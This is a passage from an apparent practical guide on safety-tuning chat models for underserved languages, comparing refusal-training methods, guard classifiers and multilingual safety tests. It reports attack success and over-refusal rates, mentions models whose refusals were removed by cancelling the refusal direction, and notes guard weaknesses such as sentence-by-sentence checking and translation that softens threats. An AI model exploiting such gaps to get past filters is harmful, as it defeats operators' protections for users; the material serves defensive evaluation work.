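The rank, or width, of the thin grids may matter less than a beginner would expect. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Southeast Asian chat model to refuse abusive prompts in Singlish. With SFT at rank 16, the model refused 93.3 percent of harmful prompts and 2.4 percent of harmless ones. At rank 128, which trains eight times as many parameters, it refused 98.5 percent of harmful prompts and 1.2 percent of harmless ones. The share of harmful prompts that got a toxic answer fell only from 10.5 to 9.8 percent.

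### The Hausa study as a two-GPU recipe

Lemofouet and colleagues attached adapters to the four main weight matrices in each attention layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. They trained one version with SFT on the 3,000 post-edited examples and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to each. They used two 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, a setup a small laboratory could afford. The paper doesn't give the adapter rank, learning rate or β, so nobody could repeat the training exactly.

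Google's Gemini judged every answer. Quality and helpfulness both run from 0 to 1, with half a point for a middling answer.

| Version | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness | Quality, harmful prompts | Quality, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6 | 0.256 | 0.021 | 0.165 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 0.180 | 0.238 | 0.2025 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 0.260 | 0.350 | 0.2675 |
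| SFT and DPO, 3,000 | 11.0 | 0.255 | 0.023 | 0.1425 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 | 11.0 | 0.235 | 0.036 | 0.1325 |

For every version of the model, Gemini labelled all 500 answers to harmful prompts as safe, and the paper reports this as a perfect refusal rate. But the label covered any harmless text, whether or not it was a refusal. Of the untuned model's answers, 96.2 percent were in poor Hausa, and some were not refusals. For example, it answered a prompt about how to steal candles from a shop with rambling text about the shop.

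After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all 10,000 examples, Gemini rated 45 percent of the model's answers to harmful prompts as high or medium quality, up from about 4 percent. More than half were still poor, and the model also refused almost a quarter of harmless prompts.

Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations reduced over-refusal from 40.5 to 24.5 percent. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the more varied wording. Another possible reason is that the uncorrected set included safe answers that helped the user. Annotators had made sure every preferred answer in the post-edited set was a refusal, but the uncorrected set had no such check. The experiment can't show whether post-editing was worth the effort, because the team never trained a version on 3,000 uncorrected examples.

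#### Did DPO work?

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse but made it less fluent, because its loss doesn't reward good Hausa. The scores also suggest that the SFT adapter may have been missing when the team trained or tested the DPO versions. On over-refusal and both quality scores, the two DPO versions are much closer to the untuned model than to the SFT versions they were built on. Their sample answers are also similar. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, the untuned model and both DPO versions switched to Chinese, while both SFT versions answered in Hausa. The paper doesn't report a check that would rule out a missing adapter, so the study is weak evidence against DPO.

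Some of the scores also conflict with their definitions. Gemini had to label each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partial or refused, with a partial answer earning half a point. If the untuned model refused 9.6 percent of prompts, its helpfulness score should be at least 0.45, even if all its other answers were only partial, but the published score is 0.256. The other four rows have the same problem. The paper also marks the trained versions' quality scores on harmless prompts as awaiting confirmation against the original logs.

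Gemini was the only judge, and it didn't reliably detect false answers. Both SFT versions described *dahu* as an organisation, and Gemini rated their answers helpful and high-quality. A Hausa speaker reading 50 answers from each version would have caught this error, and probably also noticed that the DPO versions resembled the untuned model.

### Harmless prompts and over-refusal

Lim and colleagues' experiments show more clearly what the preference data should contain. Their training set had 25,000 examples built on text from Singaporean forums, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and the untuned model supplied the bad answers. Harmless prompts had a good answer but no bad one, so the researchers could use that half with KTO but not with DPO.

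| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| SFT and DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT and KTO, harmful prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |
| SFT and KTO, all prompts | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |

DPO after SFT raised over-refusal from 1.2 to 24.0 percent. KTO did slightly worse when trained on the same harmful prompts alone, so the lack of harmless prompts explains the increase better than the choice of algorithm does. This is another reason to doubt the Hausa result, where DPO seemed to reduce over-refusal even though the team had built its data from categories of harm.

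SFT alone was nearly as good as SFT and KTO together, so a team with a balanced dataset might reasonably use only SFT. KTO without SFT left fewer toxic answers (5.5 percent), but it refused only 76.5 percent of harmful prompts and its training was unstable. Lim and colleagues also designed KTO-S, a variant that changes how z₀ enters the loss. It made training smoother, but after SFT it gave an over-refusal rate of 4.1 percent, four times that of ordinary KTO.

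The abstract of the Singlish paper claims a 99 percent reduction in toxicity. The refusal rate did reach 99.6 percent, but toxic answers fell from 50.5 to 8.7 percent, a reduction of about 83 percent. Since the refusal and toxicity rates add up to more than 100 percent, at least 8.3 percent of answers must have been counted as both, perhaps because some refusals repeated abusive language from the requests.

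The low over-refusal rates may also understate how often the model refuses harmless requests. The team placed the forum texts inside 21 prompt templates, then dropped ten of the templates from the harmless set because they tended to produce toxic answers even when the text was innocent. A model could therefore learn to refuse any prompt that uses those ten templates. If the test prompts followed the same split, the over-refusal rate would not reflect this.

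#### Larger runs with MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless prompts in DPO training. After SFT, they had the model answer each training prompt several times, and a model judge labelled the answers. For a harmful prompt, they paired a refusal with an unsafe answer. For a harmless prompt, they paired a helpful answer with a needless refusal, instructing the model to refuse if it hadn't already done so. Because the tuned model rarely complied with harmful prompts, 91 percent of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus came from harmless ones.

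The table gives figures for each 7- or 8-billion-parameter chat model before training, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO. The first two columns of figures are averages over 60 languages. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in English.

| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 10.3 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 13.4 / 6.3 | 63.3 / 50.3 / 51.4 |
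| Apertus 1.5 | 2.3 / 3.0 / 1.3 | 23.2 / 13.5 / 6.0 | 80.2 / 72.8 / 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 21.5 / 4.3 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 28.4 / 19.8 | 83.0 / 75.6 / 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.9 / 1.7 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 14.1 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 67.9 / 68.5 |

DPO reduced the over-refusal rate left by SFT in all four models. Only the two Apertus models ended below their original rates, and Olmo still refused about a fifth of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts in this test were built from different English seeds than the training data, but with the same template method. On OR-Bench, a separate English test, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent, although Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of its prompts should be refused.

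Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while Apertus's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Safety examples made up only about a quarter of the SFT mixture by weight. The rest was general instruction data, and the researchers suspect its quality caused some of the loss. A team planning a school assistant should therefore test mathematics after each training stage.

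Some languages also had worse results than the averages suggest. Across 16 languages outside the SFT data, which covered 44 languages, Apertus's attack success rate fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent on average. In Hausa, one of those 16, it fell only from 11.1 to 6.9 percent. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent, even though Amharic was in the training data.

These runs used 128 GPUs, far more than a small group can afford, but the method of making pairs can work at any scale. It needs only the team's own model, a few thousand prompts, and a judge that can tell a refusal from an answer in the target language.

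### Whether English training data are enough

If refusals learned in English carried over fully to other languages, a team could download English safety data and skip most of the work in the previous section. The alternative is to train the model in the target language. In an early study, *The Language Barrier*, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B, using SFT and PPO on machine-translated preference data. Training in well-resourced languages made the model safer, but training in poorly resourced ones helped very little. They traced this to pretraining, in which the model had seen very little text in those languages. Llama 2 was a weak multilingual model, though, and later models have given more mixed results.

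Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO on RefusEU to train two Llama-based chat models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had removed the models' refusals by cancelling the refusal direction. The table gives average attack success rates across 12 European languages.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B model (%) | 70B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38 | 67.93 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 |
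| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 |

The balanced 12-language mixture was clearly the best for the 70-billion-parameter model but the worst of the four for the smaller model, although the paper describes it as the best for both. After English-only training, the larger model had an attack success rate of 19.8 percent in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak. The balanced mixture brought both below 1.5 percent.

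The balanced mixture also had 12 times as many pairs as the English one, and all the runs made three passes over their data. The larger model may have improved because of the extra languages, the extra training or both. A run with 2,889 pairs spread over 12 languages would have separated these explanations, but the researchers didn't include one.

#### Refusing in the wrong language

The comparison is fairer in runs where the researchers trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. After training in English, attacks in Latvian succeeded 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent after training in Latvian. Training in English also worked better than training in the target language for Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak, but worse for Czech and Slovenian.

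A model with a low attack rate can still answer in the wrong language. After English-only training, the smaller model answered in the language of the prompt only 47 percent of the time in the six lower-resource languages, and 23 percent of the time in Slovak. With the balanced mixture, the average was 70 percent. After training in French, the model gave unsafe answers to only 1.4 percent of Slovenian prompts, but it answered in Slovenian just 3.4 percent of the time. Someone who writes in Slovenian about suicide and gets a refusal in another language may not understand the explanation or any offer of help.

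The 70-billion-parameter model almost always answered in the right language. Most small projects can't afford to train a model that large, so the warning from the smaller model's results is more relevant to them. Krasnodębska and colleagues also used a model to score fluency and correctness, but the two published tables repeat several sequences of figures, so those scores are hard to trust.

Starting from models that do not refuse harmful requests makes the effect of training easy to see, but it may also make English training data look more useful than it is. These models had already been through safety training before other developers disabled their refusals, so a few thousand English pairs may have restored an existing mechanism that a base model would lack. The 8-billion-parameter starting point was also a community model, NeuralDaredevil, so the comparison with Meta's own chat model is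 inexact.

The study also doesn't test for over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would have scored zero in every language. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model trained on RefusEU, it gave unsafe answers to almost none of the prompts in MultiJail, the multilingual test set described earlier. That could mean the model is very safe or that it refuses constantly.

The PLLuM team trained its chat models on tens of thousands of preference pairs, all in Polish, and the models' attack success rates fell to about 1 percent. A team with only a few hundred pairs could reasonably add English ones, as long as it also includes enough refusals in its own language to keep the model answering in that language.

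#### Using the English model as a teacher

Multilingual reward gap optimization, or MPO, tries to get more from a small amount of translated data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model favours safe answers over unsafe ones in each language:

reward gap = (average ln p per token of the safe answer) − (average ln p per token of the unsafe answer)

In Llama 3.1, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and the attack success rate was 9 percent in English and 57 percent in Swahili. MPO trains the model to bring the gap in the target language closer to the English gap. For each pair, the loss is (β × target-language gap − English gap)², plus a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of English prompts. The English gap is computed with a frozen copy of the model, so a bad translation can't distort it.

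The researchers translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages with Google Translate and gave every method the same 700 pairs. Attack success rates for Llama 3.1 on MultiJail were:

| Training | Average of six languages (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.91 | 37.78 |
| SFT | 22.28 | 39.37 |
| KTO | 18.57 | 42.86 |
| DPO | 14.65 | 37.14 |
| ORPO | 11.48 | 21.27 |
| MPO | 5.98 | 10.79 |

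ORPO was the best of the established methods, which somewhat supports PLLuM's choice. SFT, KTO and DPO did not help with Swahili, where the machine translation was probably poor. MPO seems well suited to a team that has only a hundred translated examples.

An independent test by Neuwinger and colleagues was less encouraging. On MultiJail, the public MPO version of Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 3.9 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for the untuned model. Zhao and colleagues had counted an attack as successful unless the model gave a meaningful refusal, so even irrelevant answers counted as successes, whereas Neuwinger and colleagues looked for harmful content. MPO may therefore have turned many confused answers into clear refusals without stopping many dangerous ones. Clear refusals are useful, but they don't justify the claim of a fivefold gain in safety.

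### Training on a written charter

Preference training can also shape how a model handles disputed subjects that don't call for a refusal. Hernández-Cano and colleagues aligned Apertus on controversial topics using the Swiss AI Charter, a written set of principles on matters such as respectful communication, preventing harm and the limits of an AI system's role. A language model scored candidate answers by how well they followed the charter, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The training method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), uses scores for individual answers, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

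Outsiders can read and dispute the values a team is training towards more easily in a charter than in thousands of separate ratings. But the scoring model has to understand both the language and the principles, so a team using a Hausa charter would have the same problem that the Hausa study had with its judge.

Charter training also does not replace training on harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Apertus before and after its alignment stage, which included the charter training. The average attack success rate was 10.6 percent before and 10.3 percent after. The researchers' own training then reduced it to 1.4 percent.

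### Choosing a method by budget

A group without a GPU can compare existing chat models in its language. If one already refuses harmful prompts and writes well, the group may need only a guard model. If none can write the language, training on a few thousand refusals won't fix that, and the group should first look for help with continued pretraining.

With one GPU and a few hundred to a few thousand examples, supervised fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter is the sensible choice, and rank 16 is high enough for a first attempt. The examples should include at least as many ordinary questions as harmful ones, and some of the ordinary questions should mention dangerous subjects in harmless contexts. Native speakers' time is best spent on the wording of the refusals, because the model will copy that wording.

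A team with two large GPUs and several thousand examples can add a preference stage. KTO suits data in which each answer is rated individually, and ORPO or DPO suits paired answers. With any of these methods, the team should include harmless prompts, and with DPO it should also add an SFT term. The DPO and KTO runs by Lim, Krasnodębska, Neuwinger and their colleagues all used a β of 0.1, with learning rates between 0.0000005 and 0.000005. Lim and colleagues set the learning rate for this stage to a fortieth of their SFT rate. The team should save the model after SFT and release that version if the preference stage makes the model worse at the language.

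A consortium with a cluster can generate pairs from its own model, as Neuwinger and colleagues did, and mix in enough general instruction data to protect the model's other skills. It can also run the controls missing from the studies above, such as comparing equal amounts of English and native data, or corrected and uncorrected translations of the same prompts. Smaller groups could use those results to decide what their annotators should work on.

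## Adding a separate filter around the model

Even a well-trained chat model answers some harmful requests, and each extra round of training can damage its other skills. A guard model avoids that risk by leaving the main model unchanged and checking the prompts that go into it and the answers that come out. If the guard labels a text unsafe, the surrounding software can block the text, send a fixed message instead, or request a new answer from the main model.

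A guard is also easier to correct than a model. If it blocks too many questions about medicine, the team can raise the blocking threshold in minutes, whereas fixing over-refusal that a model learned in training takes another training run. The training data are also simpler to produce, because native speakers only have to label messages as safe or unsafe, not write good refusals. And the team can keep the guard when it replaces the chat model.

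But anyone who downloads open weights can still run the model without the guard.

### PLLuM's Guard

The PLLuM team's filter, called Guard, is a server that sits between the user's application and the Polish model. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers whose applications already use that format don't have to rewrite them. Kocoń and colleagues built it with Guardrails AI, an open-source framework with hundreds of ready-made checks. A request goes through five steps:

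1. A detector replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and national identity numbers in the prompt with placeholders.
2. Guard works out whether the prompt is in Polish, English or a mixture, and runs the filters for that language.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. Guard removes personal data from the answer and filters it separately.
5. Guard delivers the answer, asks the model to repair it or sends a refusal.

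Word rules quickly block slurs, known attack phrases and other banned expressions, while three classifiers check for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. All three classifiers use HerBERT, a Polish model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it. The team froze HerBERT and trained an adapter for each task, which is a set of small extra layers inserted into the model. This saves memory because the classifiers can share one copy of HerBERT.

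How Guard handles a violation depends on how the application receives answers. In synchronous mode, Guard checks the whole answer after the model finishes writing it. If the answer fails, Guard sends the model a repair prompt, an instruction to rewrite or remove the offending passage, and runs the checks again. Operators can have Guard return a fixed message instead. The user sees nothing until this process ends, and each repair adds to the wait because the model has to write again.

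In streaming mode, the user sees the answer as the model writes it. Guard holds back each sentence until it is complete, checks it and passes it on if it finds no violation. Because the user has already read the earlier sentences, Guard can't repair the answer, so at the first violation it stops the answer and sends a refusal. Checking sentences one at a time may miss harm that becomes clear only over a whole paragraph. It also gives a long answer more chances to set off a false alarm.

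#### How well it did in tests

Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.913 | 0.936 | 0.923 |
| Erotic content | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Verbal aggression | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.760 |

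The F1 for verbal aggression is inconsistent with the precision and recall. F1 always lies between the two, and here the formula gives 0.66. Averaging the F1 scores for aggressive and neutral texts would give about 0.77, so the team may have reported that kind of average in this row. Either way, the classifier misses about a third of aggressive texts, and more than a third of its flags are wrong. A shortage of examples can't fully explain these errors, since the erotic-content classifier did much better with slightly fewer examples (about 23,500 compared with 25,400).

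The team also tested Guard as a whole on 1,600 items from an independent ethics board, 1,000 that it should stop and 600 that it should allow. Guard classified 94 percent of them correctly. The published precision and recall are consistent with Guard stopping about 92 percent of the items it should stop and allowing about 95 percent of the rest.

Kocoń and colleagues write that Guard reduces unsafe answers by an order of magnitude. That is plausible for a model without safety training, such as PLLuM's instruct versions. But in the team's own tests, the chat versions already gave unsafe answers to only about 1 percent of harmful prompts, so Guard can prevent far fewer of them there, and it will still raise false alarms.

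### False alarms when few messages are harmful

A guard's precision can be far higher in a test than in use, because harmful text usually makes up a much larger share of test sets than of real conversations. The test set for PLLuM's harmful-content classifier had 3,461 harmful texts and 3,441 neutral ones. The classifier's recall of 0.936 means it caught about 3,240 of the harmful texts, and its precision of 0.913 implies that it also flagged about 309 neutral ones, a false-alarm rate of 9 percent.

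Suppose users then send 10,000 messages, of which 1 percent are harmful. The classifier catches about 94 of the 100 harmful messages, but it also flags 9 percent of the 9,900 harmless ones, or nearly 900. Fewer than one flag in ten is correct. In general:

precision = (recall × harmful share) ÷ (recall × harmful share + false-alarm rate × harmless share)

The false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1 percent for half of the flags in this example to be correct. Guard as a whole wrongly stopped about 5 percent of the allowed items in the ethics test. At that rate, 9,900 harmless messages would produce about 500 false alarms. The real number could be lower, because an ethics board probably writes trickier items than most users do.

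A team can estimate the filter's false alarm rate before launch by running it on a thousand ordinary messages in the target language and counting how many it flags. The team can then set the threshold according to how many false alarms it will accept.

A second guard can help, and it needs to check only the messages that the first one flags. If it had the same error rates as PLLuM's classifier and made its mistakes independently, about 88 correct flags and 80 false ones would remain. The real gain would be smaller with two guards trained on similar data, because they will often make the same mistakes, so a local classifier and a general guard are a better pair than two general guards.

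### Which languages the general guards cover

The best-known guards support few underserved languages. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) lists eight languages for Meta's Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. PolyGuard, which the RefusEU team used to check its data, covers 17, including Polish, but relies heavily on machine-translated training examples. WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma are mainly for English.

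*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained on 386,661 examples in nine languages, which were based on an English safety dataset. According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, its developers used language models to produce culturally adapted examples, removed weak ones with a safety classifier and had native speakers check the results.

A guard may work in a language its developers never listed, because most guards start from a multilingual language model. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests this in ten African languages. It notes that PolyGuard, CultureGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard were not explicitly trained on African languages. It also tests OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies the operator's written rules instead of a fixed list of harms.

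UbuntuGuard is a benchmark that tests whether a guard can tell when a chatbot has broken its rules. It starts from English questions by experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a chatbot, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers translated everything with Google Translate. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

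| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B (chat model) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

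The test is unfair to the first four guards because they detect fixed kinds of harm, and a chatbot can break a rule without producing any of them. This helps explain why Llama Guard did badly even in English. If half of the conversations break the rules, as the design implies, a guard that flagged every conversation would score 67, so PolyGuard's steady 60 is not evidence that it can handle African languages.

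A small team using gpt-oss-safeguard can get better results by keeping the rules in English, even when the conversation is in another language. Translating the rules too lowered the 20-billion-parameter version's score by about 7 points and the larger version's by almost 30. Some of that loss may come from bad translations. An automatic check gave the Igbo conversations an average quality score of 92 but the Igbo rules only 43. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped the worst pairs, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 to 98, but native speakers checked only 20 pairs in each of four languages.

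#### Missed harm and needless flags in African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on a simpler task, labelling single prompts as safe or unsafe. Grok 3, a chat model from xAI, wrote scenarios for the countries where ten African languages are spoken, with two harmful and two harmless prompts for each scenario. In a scenario about fraudsters who pose as aid agencies for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a harmful prompt asks for a fake fundraising email and a harmless one asks how to register a charity there. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations. The resulting test set has about 1,000 prompts per language.

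The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an average F1 of 53.1 in the African languages. About half of the prompts are harmful, so random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards more often flagged harmless ones. A team needs to know which error its guard tends to make, because lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones.

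The best open model in this test was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a chat model adapted to African languages, which scored 90.6 when asked to label the prompts. Llama 3.3, another chat model, did better than most guards in UbuntuGuard. A project that has already adapted a chat model to its language could try using it as the guard before training anything else. The project should check how many harmful prompts the model catches before relying on it, since a Southeast Asian chat model described below caught only 15 percent until researchers trained it for the task.

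### Guards made for one language or region

#### Small classifiers for Polish and African languages

The HerBERT classifier in *PL-Guard* comes from NASK, one of the PLLuM institutions, but is separate from the three classifiers in PLLuM's Guard. Annotators checked and corrected the labels on more than 7,000 prompts and answers. The researchers set aside 900 for testing and used the rest for training, either alone or with two larger sets of translated examples. They also made a version of the test with typing errors and missing Polish accents. The last column of the table comes from a different test, translated from the English WildGuard data.

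| Guard | Polish test | With typing errors | Translated WildGuard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B, unmodified | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B, trained on all three sets | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | not reported |
| HerBERT, Polish team's data only | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.678 |
| HerBERT, trained on all three sets | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.828 |

On clean Polish text, the best HerBERT model, the retrained Llama Guard and PolyGuard are nearly tied. HerBERT handles typing errors better, which matters because many people leave out accents when they type on a phone. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained HerBERT on two 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs.

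The last column shows the weakness of training only on a small local dataset. The version trained only on the team's 6,487 examples scored 0.927 on a test from the same source but 0.678 on the translated test, well below the unmodified Llama Guard. Adding translated examples mostly fixed this. A team that labels its own data should test the guard on prompts from another source as well. The version with the most training data scored only 0.638 on an English translation of the Polish test, so it would be a poor choice for people who switch between the two languages.

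Azime and colleagues applied a similar approach to ten African languages at once. They trained AfroXLMR, a text-reading model with 270 million parameters, on their own prompts in those languages and in English, plus English prompts about 40 countries. They describe the result as competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger. But ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1, so it is a weak standard for comparison. The dataset may be more useful than the guard, because other teams can use it to train a classifier in a language they know.

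#### Local knowledge in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore's government technology agency built its first guard because general moderation services handled Singlish badly. Foo and Khoo (2024) report in *LionGuard* that it beat those services by 14 percent at separating safe from unsafe text. Its successor, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), covers English, Chinese, Malay and, partly, Tamil. The team gets embeddings from OpenAI and trains only a small classifier on top, much as the Apertus team did for its training data. LionGuard 2 did better than several commercial and open systems across 17 benchmarks, and the Singapore government uses it.

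This design needs almost no computing power of its own, but every message has to go to OpenAI. That may be unacceptable for a health service, and the team would have to retrain the classifier if OpenAI withdrew the embedding model.

Breeze Guard shows what a general guard can miss even in a language with plenty of text. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, built this 8-billion-parameter guard for Taiwanese Mandarin. In one common local scam, a caller says that an online order was set up as instalments by mistake and tells the victim to cancel them at a cash machine. Hsu, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 harmful prompts about such local risks and 200 similar harmless ones for *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). Breeze Guard had an F1 of 0.86 in its faster mode, compared with 0.69 for IBM's Granite Guardian. On scams, Breeze Guard scored 0.85, or 0.93 when it reasoned before answering,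 while Granite Guardian scored 0.18.

Breeze Guard's local knowledge did not help on every test. Granite had a perfect score on political manipulation and did better than Breeze Guard on both English benchmarks. Breeze Guard also checks only prompts, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a guard gets its cultural knowledge mainly from the language model it is built on, and that fine-tuning can't easily add it. Their evidence is two insults that their own chat model recognised and IBM's didn't. A stronger test would be to train IBM's model on the same 12,000 synthetic examples and compare the two guards. Without that comparison, the improvement could come from the training examples, which cover the same six kinds of harm as the test. The question matters for languages with no locally trained model, where fine-tuning a general one may be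 the only option.

#### Translated data in Southeast Asia

Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, trained a guard for English and nine other languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, on two RTX 3090s, graphics cards made for gaming. They started from SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter Southeast Asian chat model, and trained a low-rank adapter on 14,800 prompts, made up of about 1,480 English prompts and their translations. The guard caught 97 percent of harmful prompts in all ten languages combined, compared with 49 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B. Its F1 was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter version and 26 percent for the larger model without the adapter.

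These scores are probably much too high for real use. Shan and Yang took all the prompts from English datasets and ran them through Google Translate, although the review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes the data as partly local. Training and test prompts came from the same datasets. All the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from other datasets, so the guard could score well by recognising each source's style. Unlike Breeze Guard, it never had to distinguish a question about preventing fraud from a request to commit it. The low cost of training is the useful result for a small team. To trust such a guard, the team would need harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and test messages written by speakers of the language.

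### Choosing a guard and paying for it

Model size gives a rough estimate of how much memory and computation a filter needs. At two bytes per parameter, a 270-million-parameter classifier takes about half a gigabyte of memory and can run on an ordinary server without a GPU. An 8-billion-parameter guard takes 16 gigabytes and about 30 times as much computation per token. It also processes more tokens, because guards like Llama Guard receive a description of every kind of harm along with each message, while HerBERT receives only the message. Checking both prompts and answers means running the guard twice per exchange, and a guard that writes out its reasoning needs still more computation.

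Translating messages into English first makes sense when a team has good machine translation but no labelled data and no guard that works in the target language. The study by Bell and colleagues described earlier supports this, but mostly for languages with more text than the smallest ones have. Translation makes every message slower and more expensive to process, and a translator that softens threats will hide them from the guard.

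Translating text for an English guard is most attractive when the service already depends on translation, as in the system that Zamir and colleagues built for Inuktitut. There the English model reads a translation of the user's message, so the guard can check the same text without any extra translation. If the translator softens a request, the model also receives the softer version. However, an error in translating the answer back into Inuktitut could make safe advice dangerous after the guard has approved it.

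Zamir and colleagues estimate translation quality without reference translations. They translate English sentences into the target language and back, then measure how closely the result matches the original. Their test set covers 25 subjects but leaves out adult content, so a team choosing a guard should add its own examples of threats, slurs and sexual language.

A broad multilingual guard is the sensible choice for a language it officially supports, or one where it does well on a few hundred local messages. It needs no training and may already recognise widespread harms such as requests for weapons. The team has to pay for a GPU unless it already has one with spare capacity. For languages outside the official list, gpt-oss-safeguard with rules written in English is worth testing before the guards with fixed categories, although even its smaller version has 20 billion parameters.

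A local classifier is the better choice once a team has several thousand labelled messages and a model that represents the language well. It costs the least to run, which matters more as the number of users grows, and it can learn to recognise local scams and insults that a general guard misses. However, at 20 seconds per message, three people labelling the same 6,000 messages would need about 100 hours in total, before discussing disagreements. The team would also need to keep adding examples as scams and slang change.

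## Testing safety in the target language

PLLuM, RefusEU and MSafeTemp tested safety with thousands of prompts and used language models to label the answers. A small team can run a useful test with a few hundred prompts, as long as native speakers read some of the answers.

### A procedure for a small team

A reasonable start is 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in the target language, plus English versions. The team runs every prompt through the starting model, the tuned model, and the tuned model with its guard, using the same settings each time. A model judge labels every answer, and native speakers check a sample of the labels.

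| Part of the test | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts in English and the target language | Safeguards that work only in English |
| Harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones | A model that refuses too much |
| A check of each answer's language and fluency | Gibberish or foreign-language refusals that count as safe |
| Localized harmful prompts | Failures that translated English prompts miss |
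| Native speakers' labels for a sample of answers | A judge that mislabels answers |

#### Choosing the prompts

A model's overall rate of unsafe answers depends on the mix of harms tested. MSafeTemp's main test expands 200 requests from HarmBench, an English dataset, into 60 languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues ran it on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.1 percent of prompts about misinformation and 3.8 percent of those about harassment and bullying. Its overall rate was 10.1 percent, but would have been about 7 percent without the misinformation prompts. A team should report results for each kind of harm separately and keep the mix constant when it compares models.

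A model may also refuse one version of a request and comply with another. Olmo 3.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model, gave unsafe answers on 13.7 percent of MSafeTemp templates when the researchers scored one version of each, and on 34.8 percent when they scored every version and counted templates with at least one unsafe answer. A team can estimate a failure rate better with 300 different requests than with 60 requests in five versions each. It can write extra versions of its most dangerous requests to find weak spots.

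Harmless prompts should share the wording and structure of harmful ones, as the introduction's question about keeping a well clean does. Otherwise a model can pass by refusing anything that sounds alarming. Two speakers of the language should agree that a prompt is harmless before it is added to the test, since raters disputed many of MSafeTemp's harmless labels.

A team that makes both its training data and its test data should keep all versions of a request in the same set. A test prompt is too easy if the model has trained on a paraphrase or translation of it. Krasnodębska and colleagues kept all 12 language versions of each RefusEU question in the same set.

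#### Checking the answers' language and fluency

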